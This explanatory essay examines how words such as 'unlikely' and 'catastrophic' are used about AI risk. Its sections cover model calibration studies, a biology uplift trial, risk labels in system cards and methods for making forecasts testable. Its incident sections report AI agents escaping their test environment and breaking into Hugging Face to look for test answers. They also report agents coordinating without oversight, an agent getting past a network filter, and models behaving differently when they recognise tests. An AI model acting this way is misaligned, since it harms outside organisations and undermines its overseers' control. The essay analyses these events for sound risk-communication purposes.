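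We can't learn from specialists' answers what the public takes "catastrophic" or "existential" to mean. Researchers could use Wark's method to find out, by showing people a range of events, from an accident that kills ten to the extinction of humanity, and asking which of them each word covers. A related experiment gives some idea of what they might find. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three futures: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second. When asked to consider the long-term consequences, about half did. Philosophers such as Ord use a separate word because of the difference between the second and third futures. Many listeners may hear "existential"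 as just a stronger form of "catastrophic", unless the speaker explains what would be lost for good.

### Language models as readers and writers

Many people now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to summarise reports or draft warnings. If a model uses "unlikely" for a different probability than readers take it to mean, the text can distort a forecast even when its facts are correct.

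Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models generally put the expressions in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", the word Kent wanted to keep free of odds. It averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people.

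The models also gave higher numbers than people to both "likely" and "unlikely". If the two words were exact opposites, their average values would add up to 100. The models' averages added up to about 96, and people's to 85. A reader may therefore think an event less probable than the model's number for the word implies, for example when the model calls a side effect "unlikely". The differences are modest, and some of the gap may reflect changes in how people use the words, because the human averages come from studies done decades ago.

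Petridis and colleagues then tested whether the models agree with themselves. They gave each model a number, asked for a phrase that described it, and in a separate conversation asked the same model to turn the phrase back into a number. The average difference between the first number and the last varied greatly:

| Model | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
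| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Answering 50 every time | 25.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Four of the 19 models, all of them small, did worse than a program that always answered 50. Most of the larger models were far more consistent.

An average error of 4.5 points is excellent for a rain forecast but could be far too large for a forecast of disaster. If a 1 per cent chance were put into words and read back as 5.5 per cent, the stated risk would have grown more than fivefold. The test drew its numbers evenly from 0 to 100, so very few were low enough to show how the models handle risks this small. Anyone using a model to summarise forecasts of extinction would be wise to tell it to copy the numbers.

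Asking a model for an explanation usually made its answers more consistent, but it also led to some clear errors. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50 per cent, and once 90 per cent. Another small model gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 per cent because it estimated how often anyone would type the question instead.

#### Choosing a word for a forecast

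In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) studied how models choose words when they write. They simulated forecasts, each made up of 100 estimates of one probability, and asked nine models to describe each forecast with one of the IPCC's seven phrases. The models also chose one of seven phrases for how certain the forecast was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The forecasts were presented as being about catastrophic floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, gambling, restaurants or sightings of the northern lights.

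Their calibration score measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers. It runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes a model for phrases it never uses. With one version of the penalty, a model that put every forecast in the right order but used only four of the seven phrases would score √(4/7), or about 0.76. A low score can therefore mean that a model cautiously kept to a few phrases, not only that it put them in the wrong order. The score also doesn't measure whether readers understand the phrases as the model means them, which calibration also requires and which even a model that ordered its phrases perfectly could fail to achieve.

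GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the phrases it chose were on average within 8 percentage points of the middle of their published ranges. The next best model scored 0.78, and most scored much lower. For certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. It used the same phrase every time it was given the same forecast, but it used mild phrases such as "somewhat certain" whether the estimates were tightly clustered or widely spread. A different way of measuring the spread raised its score to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. So even when a model reliably describes a chance as "unlikely", its wording may not show whether that judgement rests on strong or weak evidence.

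The importance of the event had no systematic effect on the models' calibration, and GPT-5.4 used its phrases in much the same way for floods as for restaurants. This consistency would follow a rule-book for probability phrases, but it could mislead human readers. If people read "a catastrophic flood is unlikely" as a tactful understatement, they will correct for tact that GPT-5.4 didn't use and estimate too high a probability. If they instead raise their estimates for severe events because mistakes about them do more harm, they will do so whoever wrote the sentence.

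Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied the words that models use to express confidence in their answers. They collected human ratings for 115 expressions of uncertainty, used them to turn each model's words into numbers, and checked whether its more confident answers were more often correct. The human ratings predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, which did worse than chance on school mathematics problems. Duan and colleagues got better results by using each model's record to estimate how likely it was to be correct when it used a given expression. Readers can't do this for a chatbot they have just started using. If it writes that an AI disaster is "very unlikely", they also need to know whether that is somebody's forecast or the chatbot's own opinion.

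## Whether the evidence supports the words

Someone who calls a risk from AI "catastrophic" may be relying on harm that has already happened, an ability that a system has shown in tests, or an argument about systems that nobody has built yet. Each of these needs a different further step before it supports the word.

### From small harms, test results and arguments to a catastrophe

Someone who relies on past harm has to show that small incidents make large ones likely. Insurers approach this by studying how quickly accidents become rarer as they become more expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of AI incidents a year that cost more than *x* dollars is

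*N*(*x*) = 20 × (*x* / $10 million)^−*a*

Twenty incidents a year then cost more than $10 million each. If *a* is 1, an incident above $1 billion happens 0.2 times a year, or once every five years. If *a* is 2, it happens once every 500 years. A short record of minor incidents might fit either value, so it could support either estimate. The formula also fails if a large incident needs something that the small ones lack, such as an AI system that people can't switch off.

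Someone who relies on a test result has to explain how the ability tested would lead to harm. For a weapon or a cyberattack, a person or an AI system has to have access to the ability, try to use it, find a vulnerable target, get past the defences and do damage on a large scale. If each of these five steps has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 59 per cent. People who accept the same test result can therefore reach very different estimates of the danger.

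An argument about future systems reaches a conclusion that no incident or test result has confirmed. A typical one has three premises: companies will build systems far better than people at planning, some of these systems will pursue aims nobody intended, and people will fail to notice or stop them in time. Experiments on today's models can make a premise more or less plausible, but the conclusion is no more certain than the least certain premise. Such an argument can support the claim that future AI would be catastrophic if these three things happened, but the statement "AI is a catastrophic risk" omits those conditions.

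### How the International AI Safety Report marks its evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the research for governments, makes similar distinctions. It calls the evidence for different risks "uneven". It finds robust real-world evidence for some, including harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security. For others, especially risks from abilities that AI doesn't yet have, the evidence comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

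The AI report describes the strength of the evidence for each risk in ordinary sentences. It states that AI-generated text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing "in experimental settings", and that real manipulation with AI is documented but not yet widespread. It also considers whether many small losses of personal autonomy could add up until they disrupt a whole society, which resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, and calls this "highly speculative". Sections on particular risks list the gaps in the evidence. The IPCC grades its findings with terms from a fixed scale, which makes them easier to compare. Readers of the AI report can tell that the evidence on manipulation is firmer than the evidence on societal disruption, but not how much firmer.

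Even "robust" evidence that a kind of harm occurs may do very little to support the word "catastrophic", because it may not show how severe the harm is. Bengio and colleagues describe fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, but add that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited.

The evidence was published before December 2025. This cutoff matters most for loss of control, because the judgement that current systems lack the abilities to cause it applies to models older than those involved in the incidents of 2026.

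### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI models do very well on written tests of biological knowledge, and people often cite the scores when they warn that a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that knowledge helps novices in the laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 worked without AI.

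Four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with AI completed the main series of three tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the group without it. The models had their safety filters turned off, so refusals by those filters can't explain the result.

The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to prove that AI doesn't help novices. The group with AI was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to a more than twofold increase. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

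Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They reasonably call the benefit "modest". Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

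The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and split the work into separate tasks. The virus was a harmless kind that scientists use to carry genes into cells. A person who wanted to cause a catastrophe would also have to obtain dangerous material and start an outbreak that health services couldn't stop. But the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

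Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The trial doesn't contradict this, because an undergraduate working alone is not a well-resourced actor. It even gives a reason to expect such uplift. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question, whereas trained scientists can discard bad suggestions and use the good ones.

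Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which uses a disaster like COVID-19 as its benchmark. "Significantly" has no number attached, and a skilled, well-funded group might have succeeded without AI. If the model saves such a group a year of work, that is significant help, but the number of additional deaths depends on what the group would have done in that year. The company's statement supports a strong word for the help but only a conditional one for the harm.

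### What OpenAI's "Critical" describes

OpenAI's public wording about its Astra model became stronger within a month. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" abilities at the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, it announced that it believed Astra had reached that level. Only the September statement reports a finding. "Cannot rule out" describes the limits of the tests, and a company that had run no tests could truthfully write the same thing.

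OpenAI's September announcement defines a model as "Critical" in cyber security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish given only a general goal.

The published evidence is strong but limited. Astra got a perfect score on a test that uses known flaws. Some of these may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and found two unknown flaws in the process. Experts then had it attack a browser and an operating system, both well defended, and it succeeded against both. The first condition requires "many" such systems, so OpenAI either has evidence it hasn't published or is generalising from a few examples. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the announcement how much the experts helped.

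News reports can turn a statement about what a model can do into one about how much risk it poses. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered Astra a "critical" cybersecurity risk. But OpenAI had applied the label to the model's capabilities, and claimed in the same announcement that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

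The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported the results in September 2026. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's test ranked the two models in the opposite order. It used decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Both results can be right, because the scenarios were different. OpenAI based its decoys on an attack by its own agents in July. It then trained Astra to respect security restrictions, so Astra may have learned to behave well in that kind of situation but less well in others. Neither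 test alone shows which model is safer, or how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

#### The damage at Hugging Face

The July attack lets people compare abilities with actual harm. OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for the test's answers.

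The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained over 17,000 events.

The known harm was much smaller. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that the attacker had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets, and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. According to Elastic, a security company, Hugging Face later reported that the only customer content the agents reached was solutions to hacking tests, in five datasets. Dubach, drawing on OpenAI's updates, reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident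 in Plain English* that the agents also made limited use of four accounts on outside services.

Much of the cost may have come from uncertainty. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* describes how staff struggled to tell real malicious code from test material that the agents had scattered through the company's systems. Whenever staff were in doubt, they rebuilt the system, eventually replacing about a third of the infrastructure. The disclosure of 16 July does not give the cost of the damage. A hypothetical clean-up bill of $10 million would be a hundredth of California's threshold for a catastrophe. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which looks much like the conduct listed in the state's definition, but the harm fell far short of the threshold.

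The Washington Examiner wrote that the scope of the incident was "much larger than previously believed". It was comparing the number of attackers, as METR had found hundreds of attacking agents where people had assumed one or two. The damage didn't grow with that number, but a reader who sees "700 agents" in a headline may well imagine a disaster of that scale.

### What contained incidents show about larger ones

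People stopped the Hugging Face attack, and it now serves as proof both that safeguards work and that they don't. It matters that Hugging Face was the one that detected the intrusion, removed the attacker and revoked the stolen credentials. According to Fortune, OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week after it happened. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had.

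OpenAI found that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months before it, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The attack was contained in the sense that the victim ended it, but OpenAI had lost track of its own agents. A hospital with a small computing staff might have taken far longer to notice them.

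Other incidents in 2026 also ended with people in charge. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI then stopped the training run. Some of these incidents would probably count as loss of control under the EU's Code of Practice but not under the International AI Safety Report's narrower definition.

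A handful of contained incidents says little about the next one. If people contain all of *n* independent and similar incidents, the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Five successes in a row can't rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that as many as 45 per cent of such incidents would get out of hand. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take about 59 successes in a row, and the models would have changed by then.

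The harm may also have been small because the agents' aims were limited. According to Fortune, Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thinks the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If agents with the same access had tried to erase data, the damage might have been much worse. If so, the small loss is evidence about the agents' aims but hardly any about how strong the defences were.

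The incident supports some premises of arguments about future loss of control much better than others. Agents left a test environment, organised themselves without instructions and acted for days without their developer noticing, all of which a sceptic could have called speculation before July. But the incident did not reveal whether people could regain control from a system determined to keep it. Warnings of permanent loss of control depend on the premise that they could not, and the evidence for that premise still comes from theory and laboratory experiments.

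Outsiders know less about the months before the attack than about the attack itself. OpenAI said in an update to its first notice that it had advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its understanding of what the models had done. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July. Readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI for the behaviour that began in May, and for the claim that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which it bases on tests it ran afterwards.

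### "Low" and "very low"

Reassuring descriptions of risk need evidence as much as alarming ones do. Anthropic regularly sums up the dangers of a new model in a word or two. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible". In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) called catastrophic risks "low" given its current safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 uses "very low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 uses the same phrase for Fable 5, a more capable model with which it compares Opus 5. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the rating for Opus 5 itself. The rating for Opus 5.5, released in September, was "low".

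| Model | Label | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | The model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe |
| Opus 4.8 | Low, given current safeguards | Catastrophic risks from releasing the model |
| Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models | Alignment risk |
| Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview | Alignment risk |
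| Opus 5.5 | Low | Misalignment risk |

The labels don't all cover the same risks. The label for Opus 4.6 leaves out threats in which people deliberately cause the harm, such as terrorism. The label for Opus 4.8 also covers chemical and biological weapons. Two equally dangerous models could therefore get different labels, if one is rated "low" for all catastrophic risks and the other "very low" for only some of them.

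The quoted wording for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 gives a comparison instead of a range. The comparison is useful because it shows the direction of change, but the labels can hide the size of the change. If "very low" meant anything below 1 per cent, the risk could rise 90-fold, from 0.01 to 0.9 per cent, and still be labelled "very low". A further rise to only 1.1 per cent would then change the label to "low". The labels alone therefore don't show how much the risk rose between Opus 5, rated "very low", and Opus 5.5, rated "low".

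A range would also need a unit, such as risk per model or per year of use. A 1 per cent risk for each model is about a 5 per cent risk across five models, if the risks are independent. With a 1 per cent risk for each year of use, the total risk grows the longer a model stays in service. In aircraft certification, engineers measure risk per flight hour, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per hour would be far too high.

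Tests in which nothing goes wrong can support only a limited amount of reassurance. By the same formula as for contained incidents, a model that passes 300 tests might still fail once in 100, and it would take about 3 million clean tests to support a claim of one failure in a million. Even a rare failure becomes likely when a company runs many agents. If each of 1,200 agents had a one-in-1,000 chance of attempting a break-in, the chance of at least one attempt would be

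1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70 per cent

The calculation assumes that the agents act independently. Agents that exchange messages, as OpenAI's did in July, could all fail together. The calculation also assumes that models behave in tests as they do in use, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

These points don't show that "very low" is wrong. The risk report on Opus 4.6 gives an argument for its conclusion, including the monitoring and security measures Anthropic relies on, and a critic can dispute each part. METR also considered the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low. But a reader who demands a mechanism and a number for claims of "catastrophic" risk should demand the same for claims of "very low" risk.

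### The dispute over overstatement

Some critics think that catastrophic language is much stronger than the evidence supports. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who contributed to the International AI Safety Report, argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that an ability in a laboratory gives nobody much power until people put it to use, and that people can add controls at that stage. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out a catastrophe, but they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They fear that policies designed to prevent it, such as restricting advanced AI to a few companies, would leave society less able to cope with ordinary failures.

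Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from accepted physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from.

The Hugging Face attack supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because a competent security team contained it with familiar methods and the harm was small. But it also poses a problem for them, because the agents affected another company while their developer was still testing them, before the slow stage of adoption in which Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to add controls. Their argument works better for harms that need many users, such as mass unemployment, than for harms that a single developer could cause by accident.

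The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects mainly to claims about what AI can do. In September 2026 he disputed that Astra amounts to artificial general intelligence. If he is right, arguments that assume a superhuman planner are premature. But his 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* warned that even mediocre AI can be dangerous when it is unreliable and widely used. People who quote Marcus to argue against claims of catastrophe often leave out this warning.

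A common reply to such critics is that evidence of an unprecedented harm arrives too late to be useful. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. A quiet record is indeed weak evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI causes a catastrophe once in 10 years on average or once in 1,000. The chance of four quiet years is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, in the first case and over 99 per cent in the second. After four quiet years, the probability of the more dangerous case should therefore fall from 50 per cent to

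0.656 / (0.656 + 0.996) ≈ 40 per cent

So anyone who was worried at the start should still be worried, but the calculation gives no reason to start worrying. The same reply would defend a warning about any disaster that has never happened, however far-fetched, so whoever gives the warning still needs a plausible mechanism and some evidence for its steps.

Defenders of strong language also point out that experts have underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. In an earlier study by the institute, most of the experts surveyed thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in 2025.

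Participants given AI in the biology trial could use o3. In a companion study, experts and superforecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the people with AI would complete the main tasks, compared with 12 per cent of those without it. In fact, 5.2 per cent of those with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without it completed them. Forecasters had underestimated a model's score on a virology test, but they overestimated how much such models would help beginners with laboratory work. Their record is a reason to expect AI's abilities to arrive sooner than experts predict, but not to expect more harm from each ability.

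## Turning an urgency word into a testable claim

The biology trial could prove its forecasters wrong because they had predicted what percentage of novices would complete the main tasks. If they had predicted only that AI "could significantly help" amateurs, they could have pointed to the slightly better results in growing cells and claimed success. Most warnings that use urgency words are similarly vague, and making them testable takes some work.

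### The clarity test

Decision analysts, who help people choose under uncertainty, use the clarity test to check whether a question is definite enough to forecast. Ronald Howard, a founder of the field, asked people to imagine a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, including every measurement and published document, but has no judgement of her own. A question passes if she could answer it without asking what any of the words mean.

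"Will petrol be expensive next year?" fails the test, because the clairvoyant knows all the prices but not which of them count as expensive. "Will the British government's average price for a litre of unleaded petrol in the first week of June 2027 be above £1.60?" passes. The test is only about meaning, so even an absurd forecast such as "Cardinals will elect a chatbot as pope before 2030" can pass.

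The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts, found that he could score them only if he made the experts give numbers and dates. *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, discusses an open letter that a group of economists, investors and commentators sent to the chairman of the US Federal Reserve in November 2010. It warned that the bank's bond purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation", but gave no rate or date. Inflation stayed low, yet several signatories stood by the letter when Bloomberg reporters contacted them four years later. One of them, James Grant, replied that there had been plenty of inflation in financial markets, though not in consumer prices.

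The signatories may have been sincere. When a forecast has several readings, people naturally remember the one that came true, so they never find out that they were wrong. A warning that AI "could" soon do "catastrophic" harm is open to even more readings than the economists' forecast was.

### Six replacements and a check

To make a claim testable, its author has to replace the urgency words with six things:

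1. A measure, such as deaths, dollars or homes without electricity.
2. A threshold on that measure.
3. A population, such as one country or the whole world.
4. A time limit, both for when the event must happen and, if the claim includes "rapid", for how quickly it must unfold.
5. A causal condition, which specifies what AI must have contributed.
6. A judge, who decides from named records whether the event happened.

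"Catastrophic" needs the first three. "Irreversible" also needs a second measurement after a stated period, to check whether anyone has repaired the damage. The speaker replaces "could" with a separately stated probability, so that the rest of the claim describes an event that either happens or doesn't.

The causal condition is usually the hardest to write. Even a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen can't see whether the same people would have died without AI, because that is a question about something that didn't happen. The author can instead ask what an official inquiry will conclude, since its published finding is a fact. But the inquiry may be wrong, or the government may never hold one. A careful author therefore also names a panel to settle the question if no inquiry reports within, say, three years.

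Here are three precise versions of "AI could rapidly cause catastrophic and irreversible harm". Each covers events that begin between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031.

- Version A, mass death: an attack or accident kills more than 1,000 people within 30 days, and a public inquiry finds that it would not have happened without an AI system.
- Version B, lasting blackout: a power failure cuts off more than 10 million people in one country within three days, more than 1 million of them still have no mains electricity a year later, and a public inquiry makes the same finding about AI.
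- Version C, uncontrolled AI: an AI system that nobody can direct spreads within a week to computers in at least ten countries, and the cybersecurity agencies of at least three of them report that it is still running there five years later.

In a hypothetical case, a criminal gang uses an AI agent in March 2029 to attack the power grid of a country with 40 million people. Fifteen million lose power within a day. The gang loses control of the agent, which copies itself to computers in 14 countries in five days, and security agencies take another week to remove the last copy. About 1,800 people die over three weeks, most of them patients and elderly people without heating. Engineers restore power to everyone within ten months. An inquiry concludes that the gang could not have carried out the attack without AI.

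| Version | Fast enough? | Large enough? | Lasting enough? | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mass death | Yes, three weeks | Yes, 1,800 deaths | Yes, as every death is | Yes |
| B, lasting blackout | Yes, one day | Yes, 15 million people | No, power returned in ten months | No |
| C, uncontrolled AI | Yes, five days | Yes, 14 countries | No, agencies removed every copy | No |

A newspaper could report the attack as proof of the original warning, a sceptic could cite the full recovery as proof against it, and each would be right about one version of the warning.

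The final step is to check that the new sentence still means what the speaker meant, and the best way to do this is with counterexamples in both directions. If a fault in an AI navigation system sank a ferry and drowned 1,100 people, version A would come true, but a researcher who worries about extinction would say that she didn't mean this kind of accident. If a small group used AI to seize power permanently without killing anyone, she might well call that a catastrophe, yet none of the three versions would cover it. She should then reject all three and help write a fourth. Deaths are much easier to count than lost freedoms, so writers who want precision can easily end up with an exact claim about something that matters less to them.

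### Scoring two forecasters

Once a claim is precise, people can put probabilities on it and see who does better. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that is now standard in forecasting contests. For a yes-or-no question, a common form of it is

score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecaster's probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. Brier's original formula counted the errors on "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles the result.

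Suppose Ana gives version A a 2 per cent chance and Ben gives it 20 per cent. The last two rows of the table show each person's average score if they gave that same probability for 50 similar questions.

| Outcome | Ana (2%) | Ben (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Version A doesn't happen | 0.0004 | 0.0400 |
| Version A happens | 0.9604 | 0.6400 |
| 1 of 50 events happens | 0.0196 | 0.0520 |
| 10 of 50 events happen | 0.1924 | 0.1600 |

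One question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If nothing happens by the end of 2031, Ana scores better, but Ben also thought that outcome was more likely. Over 50 questions, the scores reflect whose probabilities were closer to the rate at which the events actually happened.

Neither forecaster can expect to gain by exaggerating. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the average score of someone who answers *p* is

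(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term is the same for everyone, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20 per cent therefore expects to do best by answering 20 per cent.

The score also depends on which version the judges use. Suppose Ana had given "an AI catastrophe" a 2 per cent chance without defining it. After the imagined attack on the grid, her forecast would score 0.9604 (terrible) under version A and 0.0004 (excellent) under version B.

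The Brier score distinguishes poorly between very small probabilities. If version A happens, a forecaster who gave it 2 per cent scores 0.9604 and one who gave it 0.02 per cent scores 0.9996, although the second thought it a hundred times less likely. A logarithmic score, −ln *p*, gives them 3.9 and 8.5. This makes it better for comparing forecasts of extreme events, but a single surprise can outweigh years of good forecasts.

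### Removing the disputed word

People who disagree about "catastrophic AI risk" may be able to find out what divides them by asking what each of them means by "catastrophic", without a forecasting contest. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses William James's example of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back. People who argue about whether he goes round the squirrel agree on how both of them moved, so they have nothing left to dispute once they separate the two meanings.

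For Chalmers, a dispute is verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some expression means. It can be hard to establish what people mean by a word, so he proposes a method that avoids the question:

1. Bar the suspect word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and that forms part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute isn't wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If there isn't, it probably is verbal.

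If the new sentence contains another suspect word, they bar that one too and repeat the process.

Suppose Priya says that AI poses a catastrophic risk and Daniel says that it doesn't. A friend bans the word "catastrophic" and near-synonyms such as "disastrous". The friend also bans "risk", because Priya or Daniel might use it only for chances above 1 per cent. The friend then asks them both for the probability of each of three events by 2035. The last column gives the answers of Karl, who also rejects Priya's claim.

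| AI-related event by 2035 | Priya | Daniel | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 50 people | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Kills more than a million people | 4% | 4% | 0.05% |
| Kills everyone | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

If Priya and Daniel also agree on everything else relevant, their dispute is only about the word "catastrophic", which she uses for any event that kills a million people and he reserves for human extinction. Priya and Karl disagree about the danger itself. When the friend asks why their figures differ so much, it may turn out that Karl thinks hospitals could contain a virus designed with AI and Priya doubts it. They can investigate that. If Karl also reserves "catastrophic" for extinction, their dispute is partly about the word, and they would still describe the danger differently after agreeing about hospitals.

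The two sides can also keep the word and number its meanings, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. For example, "catastrophic₁" could mean killing a million people and "catastrophic₂" killing everyone. Numbering the meanings can also show when people agree only on the wording. The financial regulator and the extinction researcher who signed the same sentence in the first section would find that the researcher meant catastrophic₂, while the regulator meant catastrophic₁ or something milder.

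The method has one exception. A disagreement may be real even if people can't state it without the barred word. Chalmers's example is a language with only one moral term, such as "good". English has plenty of other words for death and damage, so this shouldn't happen with "catastrophic", but it might with "should". Priya and Daniel could agree on every probability and still have a dispute about values, over whether governments should spend billions to prevent a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction.

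Verbal disputes can matter because, as Chalmers notes, applying words such as "torture" and "terrorism" has consequences. "Catastrophic" has legal consequences in California, so a company arguing that an incident falls outside the definition can't settle the matter by using subscripts to distinguish the word's senses.

#### How much of the real dispute is verbal

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to compare the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman podcast episodes from 2018 to March 2026. On existential risk from AI, they paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of pairs from different speakers. They then looked for the root of each disagreement. Causal claims accounted for 40.1 per cent of the roots, forecasts for 25.7 per cent, current facts for 19.0 per cent and values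 for 11.1 per cent, which leaves only about 4 per cent for definitions.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Banning the words "rapid" and "irreversible" would not resolve either disagreement.

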